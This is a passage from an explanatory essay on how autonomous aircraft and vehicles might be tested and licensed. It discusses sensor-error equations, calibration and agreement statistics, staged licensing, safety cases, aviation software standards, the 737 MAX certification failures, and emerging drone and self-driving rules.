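With perfect sensors, the equations predict track errors of −528 and −442 metres, which is impossible. The predictions are still negative when all six sensor errors are 2, just below the tested range. An engineer can therefore use the equations only for the badly degraded sensors that Costello and Xu simulated.

The minus sign in front of *r*₂ is more worrying, because it means that a less accurate radar lowers the predicted track error. If the radar's elevation error is 4 degrees and the other five errors are 5, the predicted track error at 10 miles is 390 metres, and the aircraft fails. If the radar's range error then rises from 5 miles to 7, the prediction falls to 359 metres and the aircraft passes, so a contractor paid to meet this limit could do so by fitting a worse radar.

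The cause is probably the way the simulation produced errors. To make runs repeatable, it used the same pattern of random numbers each time and changed only the scale. If the radar read slightly long at 10 miles in one run, it did so in all of them, and a larger range error may have cancelled out another mistake. The 729 runs therefore used one random sequence at 729 settings, and the tiny p-values that Costello and Xu report are weak evidence of what another sequence would produce.

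Costello and Xu recommended repeating the work with varying random errors, and later studies did. *Refining autonomous vehicle situational awareness due to varying sensor error* (2024) still found a statistically significant relationship between sensor errors and track error, but its equations could not support sound decisions. In *Using Sensor Errors to Define Autonomous System Situational Awareness* (2024), Costello, Jaramillo Cienfuegos and Xu ran each of the 729 combinations 2,000 times, for over 1.4 million simulations. They fitted linear and nonlinear models and obtained usable limits.

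These conclusions are hard to reconcile. Perhaps an equation can predict the average track error over thousands of flights but not the error on any one of them. An aircraft whose error averages 350 metres may still be 900 metres out on a critical flight. For certification, a limit on how often the error exceeds 400 metres would be more useful than a limit on the average.

### Who sets the limit?

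Experts still set all of these limits. The equations replace an opinion about whether a particular aircraft has enough information with one about how many metres of error are acceptable. This is an improvement because the officers state their opinion once, in advance, and anyone can challenge it.

Much of this test is open to challenge. At 300 knots, an aircraft covers 800 metres in about five seconds and 400 metres in under three, and fleeing three seconds late would not obviously be fatal. The direction of the error also matters. The decision to flee depends only on range, and if the track is 443 metres to one side of an enemy 10 miles away, the calculated range is wrong by only about 5 metres. Yet the angular errors, which mostly shift a track sideways, up or down, dominate both equations, so the aircraft in the worked case might fail the test and still flee at almost exactly the right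 moment.

Starting from the outcome would make more sense. Testers could simulate the whole encounter, including the enemy's weapons and the aircraft's escape, to find how much sensor error the aircraft can tolerate and still get away in time. *Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements* (Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with autonomous ships, using a traffic simulator to study how collision avoidance depends on the quality of the information it receives. *Mitigating the Impact of Sensor Uncertainty on Unmanned Aircraft Operations* (Jack) similarly relates sensor uncertainty to the separation an unmanned aircraft can achieve in civil airspace. Someone must still choose the acceptable risk of a collision, but commanders and regulators are used to answering such questions about harm.

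Knowing another aircraft's position is also only the perception part of situational awareness. The simulated aircraft never had to determine whether the approaching aircraft was hostile or about to turn away. A pilot who had a slightly inaccurate track but recognised the other aircraft as an airliner would have better situational awareness than a machine that had a perfect track but didn't recognise it.

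### Does the machine's confidence match its accuracy?

Using the equations in flight requires knowing how large the aircraft's sensor errors currently are. In the simulations, the researchers knew this because they had set the errors themselves. A real sensor may degrade without any sign, just as, in Costello and Xu's account, a pilot with poor situational awareness may not realise it. Testers therefore want to know whether a machine's stated confidence is accurate.

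Calibration is easy to check, but a useless program can be well calibrated. Suppose 900 of 1,000 landing sites are safe. A program that gives every site a 90% chance of being safe is perfectly calibrated, but it can't tell a good site from a bad one. A second program is equally well calibrated and far more helpful. It gives 900 sites a 98% chance, and 882 of them are safe. It gives the other 100 an 18% chance, and 18 of them are safe.

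The Brier score distinguishes the two programs. For each site, testers take the stated probability that the site is safe, subtract 1 if it was or 0 if it wasn't, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. The uninformative program scores 0.09 and the other about 0.03.

Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. If a program always reports 90% confidence, but is right 95% of the time in clear air and 70% in dust, it will look perfectly calibrated in a test with one dusty landing in five. Testers should report the results separately for each condition, including when a sensor has started to fail.

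### Agreement with experts

Another option is to give a panel of pilots and the machine the same scenarios, and count how often they choose the same action. If pilots accept 90 of 100 sites, a program that accepts everything agrees with them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

*κ* = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

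For the program that accepts everything, chance alone would produce 90% agreement, so *κ* is 0. Suppose another program rejects ten sites, as the pilots did, and five are sites the pilots rejected. It also agrees with the pilots on 90 sites, but chance would produce only 82% agreement, so its *κ* is 0.44.

Kappa treats all disagreements alike, although accepting a site that pilots consider dangerous is much worse than refusing one they would use. The score should also be compared with how well the pilots agree among themselves. If they differ as much as the airline pilots who graded the same filmed captain, a machine could disagree with one expert and match another. Software trained on the panel's past answers will get a high score, but it may have copied the panel's mistakes along with its good judgments. A machine that is better than the panel will lose points whenever it correctly disagrees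 with them.

Before the test, experts can write down a range of acceptable actions rather than a single correct one, and testers can score how far the machine's actions fall outside that range. This avoids penalizing harmless differences of style, but it brings back the problem of listing in advance everything that matters.

### Human crews on the same scenarios

Testers can have crews and the machine attempt the same landings, then score both on the results. Scoring both this way avoids treating the expert's choice as the right answer. This comparison was the main thing missing from the AACUS trials.

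Testing the machine and human crews on the same scenarios is more efficient, because only the cases with different outcomes show which is better. Suppose both succeed in 170 of 200 difficult simulated landings and both fail in 12. In the remaining 18, only the crews fail in 14 and only the machine fails in 4. If they were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time.

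Joslin cites Alan Turing's test as a basis for his intervention scale. In that test, an examiner questions a person and a computer without knowing which is which. Joslin's scale is not blind in this way, because the safety pilot always knows that a machine is flying. A comparison with human crews can be blind if the assessors see only the flight path and the result.

The result of a contest depends heavily on its conditions. The software that beat a fighter pilot in the AlphaDogfight trials had perfect information about its opponent's position, which real sensors don't provide. It also took head-on gun shots that safety rules forbid in training. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim as finding out whether software could learn basic fighter manoeuvres. The trials were a reasonable way to do that, but they were not designed to show that the software was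 fit to fly an aircraft.

A developer can get a flattering result by choosing scenarios that suit the machine, training it for millions of runs in the test simulator, or comparing it with crews who have never used that simulator. An independent team should choose the scenarios and keep them secret until the test. The crews should be typical of those the machine would replace and have time to get used to the equipment.

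Even if a machine fails less often than human crews in a fair comparison, the cases where only the machine fails need review. In the example, the machine fails 16 times and the crews 26, but four of the machine's failures are in cases where the crews succeed. The Navy might accept those four if they are marginal landings in gusty wind. But if in one of them the machine lands on a person whom any crew would have seen, every helicopter with that software could make the same mistake.

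## Could a machine earn a licence in stages?

Suppose an autonomous helicopter lands more safely than human crews on calm days over open ground, but nobody has compared them on gusty days among trees. An authority could let it fly in the first set of conditions now and decide about the second later. This approach, called evidence-based licensure, lets a system do more, within stated limits, as evidence of its dependability accumulates.

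Tate and colleagues set out this idea in 2016 at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon. They start from the driving licence, which lets its holder drive certain vehicles for certain purposes. A car licence doesn't cover motorcycles or guarantee that the holder will never crash. A machine's licence would specify its missions, its environments and its concept of operations, or how people will use and supervise it.

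One example is an unmanned aircraft that plans its own reconnaissance flights. High winds push it off its path and make its estimate of its own speed less accurate, so it may hit trees, buildings or utility poles. Its first licence might cover light winds over flat ground. The next licences could add either stronger winds or obstacles, but not both, because wind is most dangerous near obstacles. A general licence would come last.

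An authority might also license only particular pairings of human and machine, as Tate (2019) suggests in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*. This could have helped with the sandbags that TALOS mistook for obstacles. TALOS might have earned a licence for use with marines trained to leave the landing spot bare, even if not with marines who followed standard practice.

Testers need a way to judge the machine's behaviour, which Tate and colleagues call a normative oracle. It consists of a standard of good and bad behaviour, a way of comparing the machine's behaviour with that standard, and a score. Testers don't need to know the best decision in advance. Choosing a route over rough ground may be hard, but anyone can tell afterwards that a vehicle got stuck. Some oracles will still be experts giving their opinion.

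Tate also wants testers to record why a machine acted as it did. If it hits a tree, it may have failed to see the tree, to recognise it, to understand that trees are solid or to plan a way round. It may also have chosen to hit the tree to avoid something worse. He argues that a machine that consistently acts for the right reasons will be dependable in situations nobody tested. Evidence of those reasons would be valuable, but testers may not find any in a neural network that turns images directly into commands.

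### A supply helicopter in four stages

The table shows how a licence for a supply helicopter might grow. The stages and numbers are only an illustration.

| Stage | What the helicopter may do | Evidence needed first | Grounds for suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Land at surveyed pads by day in light wind, with a safety pilot aboard | Proofs of the landing rules, simulated landings, tests of the run-time monitor | The monitor fails, or nobody can explain why the pilot had to take over |
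| 2 | Land at the same pads with nobody aboard and a cleared area around each pad | 300 clean landings in stage 1 | It lands off the pad, or people keep entering the cleared area |
| 3 | Land by day on unprepared ground that a trained marine has inspected | Landings at many kinds of site with a safety pilot aboard again, and a comparison with human crews | Failures exceed the agreed rate, or it meets an obstacle of a kind nobody tested |
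| 4 | Choose its own site on ground nobody has inspected, including in dust | A good record in stage 3, and tests in brush and dust, separately and together | As in stage 3, or an enemy finds a way to mislead it |

After 300 clean landings in stage 1, we can be 95% confident that the helicopter fails on at most about 1% of landings. That would be a poor record for a crewed helicopter, but a failure in stage 2 should harm only the machine and its cargo, as with the unmanned aircraft that NAVAIR expects to crash and keeps away from people.

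Tate and colleagues would let a system enter service once its restricted abilities are useful enough, then use data from that service to support a wider licence. If ten helicopters each made five landings a day between pads, they would complete 3,000 landings in two months. If there were no failures, these landings would lower the upper bound on the failure rate to 0.1%.

However, landings on pads provide almost no evidence about landings in brush, so the safety pilot has to return before stage 3. A programme manager may see this as a step backwards, and a commander who is short of supplies may want to skip it. It therefore helps to separate the people who want the licence from those who grant it. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes a scheme for cars by De Gelder and Den Camp, in which the developer applies, an assessor examines the vehicle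 and advises, and an authority sets the requirements and decides.

The authority also has to decide beforehand what would suspend the licence. The same survey describes a framework by Myers and Saigol with two kinds of rule. Prescriptive rules must always hold, and risk-based rules limit how often bad outcomes may happen. For the helicopter, one landing within 30 metres of a bystander could suspend the licence, whereas hard touchdowns might do so only if they became frequent.

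Suppose the licence allows one hard touchdown in 1,000 landings and the authority reviews the record every 500 landings. If two hard touchdowns trigger a suspension, a helicopter that exactly meets the limit has a 9% chance of suspension at each review. Raising the trigger to three lowers that to 1.4%. But if the helicopter's rate of hard touchdowns rises tenfold, its chance of suspension at the next review is 96% with a trigger of two and only 88% with a trigger of three.

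Suspending a program grounds every helicopter that runs it, so the authority may hesitate to act on weak evidence. Staged licences make the decision easier because the fleet can return to an earlier stage and keep flying. Marines in the field would lose their deliveries, but flights between pads could continue.

### Driving tests and drug trials

Most other proposals for licensing machines concern cars. In October 2024, Henry Liu, who runs the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, called for a national driving test that these vehicles would have to pass before using public roads. According to Transport Topics' *Expert Proposes Driver's Test for Autonomous Vehicles*, the test would check whether a vehicle can turn left without a green arrow, halt at a stop sign, and detect and yield to a small pedestrian. Liu expects companies that are ready for large-scale deployment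 to pass easily. Such a test would keep the worst vehicles off the road, but it wouldn't show which of the vehicles that pass deserve a wider licence.

Cummings, who proposed certifying autonomous weapons, has also proposed adapting human licensing examinations to autonomous systems. In a radio interview, *What a Navy Pilot Says About Driverless Cars* (2018), she pointed out that commercial pilots take annual check rides, in which they must show an examiner that they can operate the aircraft under uncertainty. Drivers of highly automated cars take no similar test. A check ride seems a better model for machines than a driving test, because the examiner can introduce an unexpected failure and because the pass expires.

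London and Danks (2018), in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, base their approach on how new medicines are regulated. They argue that ordinary vehicle standards assume a known context. Cruise control can have a fixed standard because the driver decides whether the road is suitable for it. A driverless car has to identify its situation before choosing what to do, and nobody can list every situation in advance. Similarly, doctors don't know everything that affects whether a new drug works.

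London and Danks propose approving a whole "ensemble", which includes the hardware, the software and the developer's assumptions about where the vehicle will operate. A delivery truck approved to drive only between an airport and a few depots would need separate approval to deliver to any address in the city, because the same truck would then belong to a different ensemble.

Their process has three phases:

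- In early-phase testing, developers use simulations and controlled tracks to find where the vehicle starts to fail.
- In transitional testing, they take it onto real roads under close monitoring, starting in ideal conditions and adding harder ones.
- In confirmatory testing, they measure its reliability in uncontrolled conditions, at first with trained engineers supervising and logging every intervention.

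A regulator would approve the vehicle only for contexts in which it had met the benchmarks, and would keep monitoring it afterwards. On this view, two million miles without an accident is weak evidence unless the developer can also describe the conditions in which the vehicle drove them.

London and Danks concede that their scheme would slow development and that companies might gain undue influence over the regulator. They also accept the ethical objection that, unlike patients in a drug trial, other road users never agreed to share the road with a vehicle on trial. They reply that some learning on real roads is unavoidable, and that it is better to have a regulator who can stop it. This reply is reasonable as long as the earlier phases have removed the risks that developers could have found without involving the public. The comparison with medicine is also weaker because a drug's formula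 stays the same after approval, while a car's software may change every few weeks.

In *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems*, Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026) argue that familiar licensing routines, such as driving exams, may build trust better than technical checklists. This is plausible because most adults know what a driving test involves, but few could follow a proof about a neural network. However, an exam could also reassure people more than the evidence justifies.

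By contrast, Xu, Costello's co-author, expects that certification will have to shift from written tests, supervised hours and driving tests to taking an algorithmic system apart and testing the pieces, according to the abstract of her talk at KAUST, a Saudi university. The two positions are compatible if the exam is the public part of an approval that also requires the technical evidence.

### What an examination takes for granted

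The main objection to testing machines the way we test people is that tests for people leave out what every person can do. Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on driverless car safety, makes this argument in *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric (Metrics Episode 4)* (2020). He points out that a driving test doesn't include a burst tyre or failed brakes. The examiner lets the applicant drive anyway because a birth certificate shows that the applicant is a 16-year-old human, which is a proxy for becoming more careful when something seems wrong, understanding consequences and usually finding a reasonable response to the unexpected. A machine can pass the same test without any of these abilities.

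Fisher and colleagues propose testing separately for the abilities that a human licence assumes. For example, pilots know that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, and they can tell when an unfamiliar sound means something is wrong. Some requirements for human pilots also become unnecessary. Software has no ego, for instance, so it does not need to be checked for oversensitivity to criticism of its flying.

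This would improve any examination, but nobody can know when the list of abilities is complete. People notice a shared ability mainly when a machine turns out to lack it, as when TALOS chose a landing spot too close to bystanders.

Koopman's remedy is good engineering. Aircraft makers establish safety through careful design, and use tests to check that the design process worked. For a machine seeking a licence, evidence of careful engineering would take the place of the birth certificate. It is a weaker substitute than it sounds, because long experience shows that humans cope reasonably well on the road, while there is much less experience connecting a development process with good judgement in software. Still, careful engineering can prevent many faults that a short examination would miss.

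Staging instead limits the harm that a missing ability can cause. If the helicopter in stage 2 doesn't account for how fragile people are, the cleared area should prevent the worst consequences. This protection gets weaker at each stage. By stage 4, somebody has to believe that the helicopter will behave sensibly when people appear unexpectedly, and clean landings on empty pads are weak evidence for that.

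### The case behind each licence

Before granting a licence, the authority needs to see how the evidence supports it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Tate and colleagues use the broader term "dependability case" because the argument can also cover security or whether the system does its job. A small safety case for stage 2 might look like this:

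- Claim: the helicopter will injure someone in at most one landing in 10,000 at the surveyed pads.
  - At most 1% of landings fail. Evidence: 300 clean landings in stage 1.
  - Someone is inside the cleared area during at most 1% of landings. Evidence: range records of 300 landings with nobody inside.
  - A failed landing ends inside the cleared area. Evidence: simulated failures and tests of the run-time monitor.

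The argument from these statements to the claim is that an injury requires both a failed landing and a person within reach, and 1% of 1% is one in 10,000. Each 1% bound has 95% confidence, so the confidence that both hold is at least 90%, provided the third statement is also true.

Writing the argument down lets a critic find its weak step. The multiplication assumes that people are no more likely to be in the cleared area when a landing fails than when one succeeds. If marines run forward to help whenever an approach looks bad, the real risk could be far higher than one in 10,000.

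UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires developers to write a safety case. Koopman describes himself as the standard's primary author in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023). UL 4600 lists topics the case has to address, from sensors to maintenance, and calls for an independent assessment. The list helps developers who might otherwise forget a hazard. But the standard doesn't set a number of test miles or a maximum crash rate, so two companies could both follow it and accept quite different levels of risk.

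The University of York publishes guidance on building such arguments. Its method for machine learning, AMLAS, has six steps: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At the data step, for example, the developers of a landing program would have to show that its training images included enough thin bushes and small rocks. A companion method, SACE, covers the whole autonomous system in its surroundings, including how the system behaves outside its intended conditions.

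York's guidance also covers how people and machines affect one another. In *1.2.1 Considering human/machine interactions*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf observe that safety analyses tend to concentrate on technology, although roads are social places and an automated car changes how the drivers around it behave. The marines who run towards the helicopter pose the same kind of problem.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticised safety cases for inviting confirmation bias. People whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The best-known example is the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a recent safety case. In 2009, an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it had assumed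 the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the main dangers. An independent adviser had approved their work without checking it properly.

Leveson would have engineers look for ways a system could cause harm instead of collecting evidence that it won't. An authority could build this into a staged licence by paying a separate team to write the case against each new stage. The developer would then have to answer the team's objections or accept tighter limits. The team would have less to criticise without the developer's written safety case, so bias towards favourable evidence is a better reason to change how people write and review safety cases than to abandon them. OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that safety cases should also cover the training of frontier models, the most capable AI systems.

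### Renewing a licence after an update

Beginners often get better by driving in easy conditions, which is one reason to give them restricted licences. *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?* (Degroat, 2015) describes a proposal by Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle of the University of Michigan to give a car that can't cope with darkness or snow a provisional licence that excludes those conditions. The car could earn a full licence after an update and a new test. But as Fortune (2015) explains, driving in good conditions doesn't prepare such a car for bad ones unless it learns from experience. The manufacturer usually has to improve the software.

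The update that prepares a helicopter for stage 3 may therefore also weaken the evidence from the landings that earned it stage 2. London and Danks want a new evaluation after any change to the ensemble, including a change in where the vehicle operates. A safety case helps limit the repeated work by showing which claims depend on which evidence. If an update changes only how the landing program classifies plants, the records of who entered the cleared area remain valid, but the 300 clean landings may no longer count as evidence. The fleet can continue stage 2 flights with the old version until the new one has passed.

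When requirements change, according to Tate and colleagues, engineers must first alter the design and then license it again, possibly with different limits. Suppose the Marine Corps decides that the helicopter should also evacuate casualties. The builders would have to change the cabin, and the authority would have to reconsider every rule that lets the helicopter turn back, because a casualty could now die if it turned back.

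Conditions can also change while the software stays the same. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, by Fisher, Collins and colleagues, proposes that the machine check whether it is still within the bounds of its certificate. It would carry one model of its own parts and another of the limits in its safety case. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second drops to 10, the machine can classify the sensor as faulty, then disregard it or notify an operator.

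Tate and colleagues similarly suggest recalling a machine if its decisions increasingly differ from the standard that testers wrote. They warn that such a check needs its own tests once it becomes part of the machine. For example, developers of the Boeing 787 built a check for misaligned data packets into the software that handled the error. Nobody monitored that software, so the developers didn't know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover.

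If a machine learns in service, Tate and colleagues would retest it at intervals, or whenever monitoring shows a problem. The retest might lead to a wider or narrower licence. If the licence is narrower, engineers may be able to restore the machine's original state. In 2016, they judged that existing methods were not good enough to support putting learning systems into service.

Learning also removes one of the advantages of identical copies. If ten helicopters learn separately, they soon run ten different programs. Their 3,000 clean landings no longer form one record, and each helicopter's 300 landings support a bound of only about 1%, not 0.1%. The Navy could avoid this by collecting data from all ten, training one new version on the ground and licensing it before installing it on every helicopter. Each change would then be an ordinary update, but a helicopter that had trouble with an unfamiliar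 plant would keep having trouble until the next version arrived.

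## How do civil authorities approve machines that fly or drive themselves?

California comes closest to granting licences in stages. A company there needs one state permit to test self-driving cars with a safety driver, another to test them without one, and a third to offer them to the public. Aviation authorities approve a design before anyone may put it into service, and they demand more evidence when a failure could do more harm.

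### How severity sets the rigour

An aircraft manufacturer lists the ways each function could fail and rates the worst effect of each failure. The rating sets the software's level under DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA published in 2011 and that US and European authorities accept. The developer has to meet objectives such as showing that the code does what its requirements state.

| Worst effect of a failure | Level | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
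|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, usually with loss of the aircraft | A | 71 | Every condition, shown to change a decision by itself |
| Hazardous, with serious injuries or a crew close to its limits | B | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| Major, with much more work for the crew | C | 62 | Every statement in the code |
| Minor | D | 26 | No set share of the code |
| None | E | 0 | Nothing |

Under Costello's rule, a helicopter may land only if the site passes all eight assessments. Two tests, one with a good site and one with a bad one, could run every statement and produce both outcomes of the decision, which is enough for Levels B and C. Level A needs nine tests, one with a site that passes every assessment and eight with sites that each fail only one, a different one each time. Those nine would catch a program that failed to check the wind, with far fewer tests than the 256 needed to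 try every combination.

The developer also has to trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, and trace the code back to the requirements. If a line serves no requirement, the developer must remove it or explain it. A reviewer who wants to know why the software rejects steep sites can therefore find the line that compares the slope with the limit.

A neural network has no such line. The code that runs it is easy to trace to a requirement to multiply and add the right numbers, but the network's behaviour depends on the numbers set in training. Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise doesn't help much either. Two tests, at 5 inches and at 10, cover every branch of the tiny network that turned an obstacle's height into a danger score. They would satisfy Level A's coverage rule but show little about how well training had set the numbers.

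### Where the rules for learned software stand

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write many of the industry's standards, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, explains why engineers cannot reliably apply the existing standards to AI. To replace those standards for machine learning, the committee is writing ARP6983, called ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. The committee was then aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). As of June, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed it as under development.

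Approval will probably take longer for programs that learn by trial and error, like the one that won the AlphaDogfight trials. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's work programme, sets a June 2027 target for a paper on what the new standard lacks for such programs.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). EASA wrote them in response to the EU's AI Act, which does not apply its duties for high-risk systems directly to aircraft but requires EU lawmakers to take them into account in aviation rules. The proposal is general. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply it to the regulations for each part of aviation. At a conference of aviation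 regulators in September 2026, EASA (2026) was still presenting the first set of rules as a proposal, along with a proposed third issue of its guidance. The second issue, from March 2024, covered machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, but not systems that act without them.

The FAA has a plan but no equivalent rules. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" AI, which stops changing before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing while in service. The FAA wants to start with low-risk uses and build on existing aviation rules. The agency also warns against personifying AI, because people must remain responsible for what they design and operate. This warning is hard to reconcile with proposals to license a machine as if it were a pilot.

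An applicant who wants to use a neural network for a critical function has to agree with the authority, case by case, on what evidence is needed. The older method can still cover some of a pilot's decisions if people have written the rules for them. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first approved on a light aircraft in 2020, picks an airport and lands if the pilot is incapacitated. Unlike TALOS, which had to judge bare ground, Autoland chooses from stored runways using factors such as weather and fuel, so engineers can trace the choice to written requirements.

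### Drones that no licensed pilot flies

The FAA's proposed Part 108, published on 7 August 2025, would make it routine to fly drones beyond the operator's sight and would move most of the responsibility from a pilot to a company. According to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*, companies would need a permit for lower-risk flights, such as package delivery on a limited scale, and a certificate with closer FAA review for riskier ones. The people overseeing the flights would not need pilots' licences. The company would instead have to train them, keep records and make sure they were fit for duty, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). Manufacturers would declare that their drones met accepted standards rather than go through full certification.

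The most disputed part of the FAA's proposed drone rule is who gives way. A drone can avoid a crewed aircraft much more easily if that aircraft broadcasts its position, but some small aircraft don't. The FAA proposed that aircraft that don't broadcast should yield to drones, except in busy controlled airspace, when using an airport or heliport, and over the most densely populated areas. Their pilots would have to spot small drones in time to avoid them. Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) reports that many commenters objected, and the FAA reopened the question for public comment for two weeks in January.

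The FAA sent its final Part 108 rule to the White House's regulatory reviewers on 10 July 2026. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the rule was still under review as the legal deadline of 7 December approached, and that the US Government Accountability Office had found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance.

### What the 737 MAX certification assumed about pilots

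The certification of Boeing's 737 MAX also relied on assumptions about how pilots would react, and 346 people died in two crashes. A function called MCAS moved the horizontal tail to lower the nose if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated when it shouldn't, the pilots would notice within a few seconds, pull back on the control column and correct the tail with the electric trim switches. If the problem continued, they would follow a memorised procedure and cut power to the motor that moves the tail. On that basis, Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major". If Boeing had rated it "catastrophic", the rules would not have allowed a single faulty sensor to cause it.

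The US House transport committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had reason to doubt the assumption. In a simulator session years before the crashes, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as catastrophic. Official guidance assumed a response time of four seconds.

On Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high. From take-off, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the crew got warnings that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. MCAS then pushed the nose down, and it could do so again five seconds after the pilots stopped trimming. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who did not correct it enough. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The previous day, another crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft. They had a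 third pilot in the cockpit, cut power to the trim motor and reached their destination.

Boeing had reminded airlines of the procedure before Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019. The crew cut the power, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail's hand wheel against the air loads. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off.

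Indonesia's investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about the crew followed industry guidelines but were wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the tail moving by itself, but had not simulated the sensor failure with all the alerts it would set off. It recommended that the FAA require Boeing to reassess the MAX with every likely combination of alerts, and require the same for other airliners. It also recommended better methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and displays that help crews decide which problem to deal with first. A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities recommended assessing how a change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once per event, and the FAA let the MAX fly again in November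 2020.

MCAS did what its requirements said, so more careful tracing from requirements to code would not have prevented this. The mistake was in the earlier severity rating, which led everyone to think less protection was necessary. On an aircraft without a pilot, engineers can't lower a rating by counting on the crew, so some failures now rated "major" will become "catastrophic" and the software will need to meet a higher level. Engineers may still be tempted to count on someone else, such as a remote supervisor watching ten aircraft or a marine on the ground. The NTSB's advice to test such assumptions with typical people and all the alerts at once applies here too.

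### Who approves a driverless car?

In Europe and Japan, an authority must approve a type of car before the manufacturer may sell it. This works best when officials can measure what they are approving, as they can under UN Regulation 157, which has been in force since 2021 for cars that keep their own lane on motorways. Its guidance includes a model of a competent driver for judging whether a collision was avoidable. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking, then takes 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. If the gap is closing at 10 metres per second, it shrinks by 11.5 metres before braking begins and by about 9.5 metres after. An automated car should therefore avoid the collision if the gap was 25 metres, but not necessarily if it was 15. Nobody has a similar formula for situations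 such as approaching a crowd outside a stadium.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars against federal standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can buy and test the cars, investigate defects and order recalls. Its standards cover equipment and specific functions, and none requires a manufacturer to show that a car can drive itself safely, so a car with ordinary controls needs no federal approval to do so. NHTSA's recent changes mostly remove obstacles to automated cars. *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (The Legal 500, 2026) describes a proposal of 23 October 2026 that would drop some requirements for manual light controls and set a standard for optional cyan lamps that identify a car as automated.

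Self-certification lets manufacturers put new designs on the road quickly and places the burden of proof on the regulator. The states, which have long licensed drivers, partly make up for the lack of prior approval with their own requirements, but these vary widely.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 treats driving as something the law can judge directly. Ministers must set safety principles under which self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a higher standard than average human driving. Judges have long experience with the idea, because British courts already convict people of dangerous driving if their driving falls far below that of a competent and careful driver.

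Each vehicle must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that is responsible for how the vehicle drives and must show that it has the money and competence for this role. The company commits a crime if it withholds safety information from the authorities or gives them false information. A person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. Making a company responsible in advance deals with part of Sparrow's worry about responsibility. Most of this remains untested, as the government doesn't expect the full scheme to operate until the second half of 2027.

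### The United Nations regulation

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two matching sets of requirements for fully automated driving. The first falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals, and the second under a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition, whose members include the United States, Canada and China. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* notes that countries can apply the second set through self-certification, so the US vote does not commit NHTSA to approving cars before sale. In January, NHTSA (2026) had asked the public how the draft might affect any future US rules.

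The 1958 version, draft Regulation 185, was not yet in force in late 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) put the wait at "roughly one month" after the vote, but the treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object. If no more than a fifth do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. That seems likely, since The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the members who voted were unanimous.

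The regulation requires a car to drive at least as well as a competent human. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it relies less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case, and monitoring of cars in use. The manufacturer must have its safety management audited, show that its simulations are credible, fit a data recorder and keep reporting on performance. This approach handles frequent updates much better than a single test before sale would. But two authorities could read similar safety cases and reach different decisions, which matters when a car approved in one country can be sold in dozens of others.

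### How California suspended Cruise

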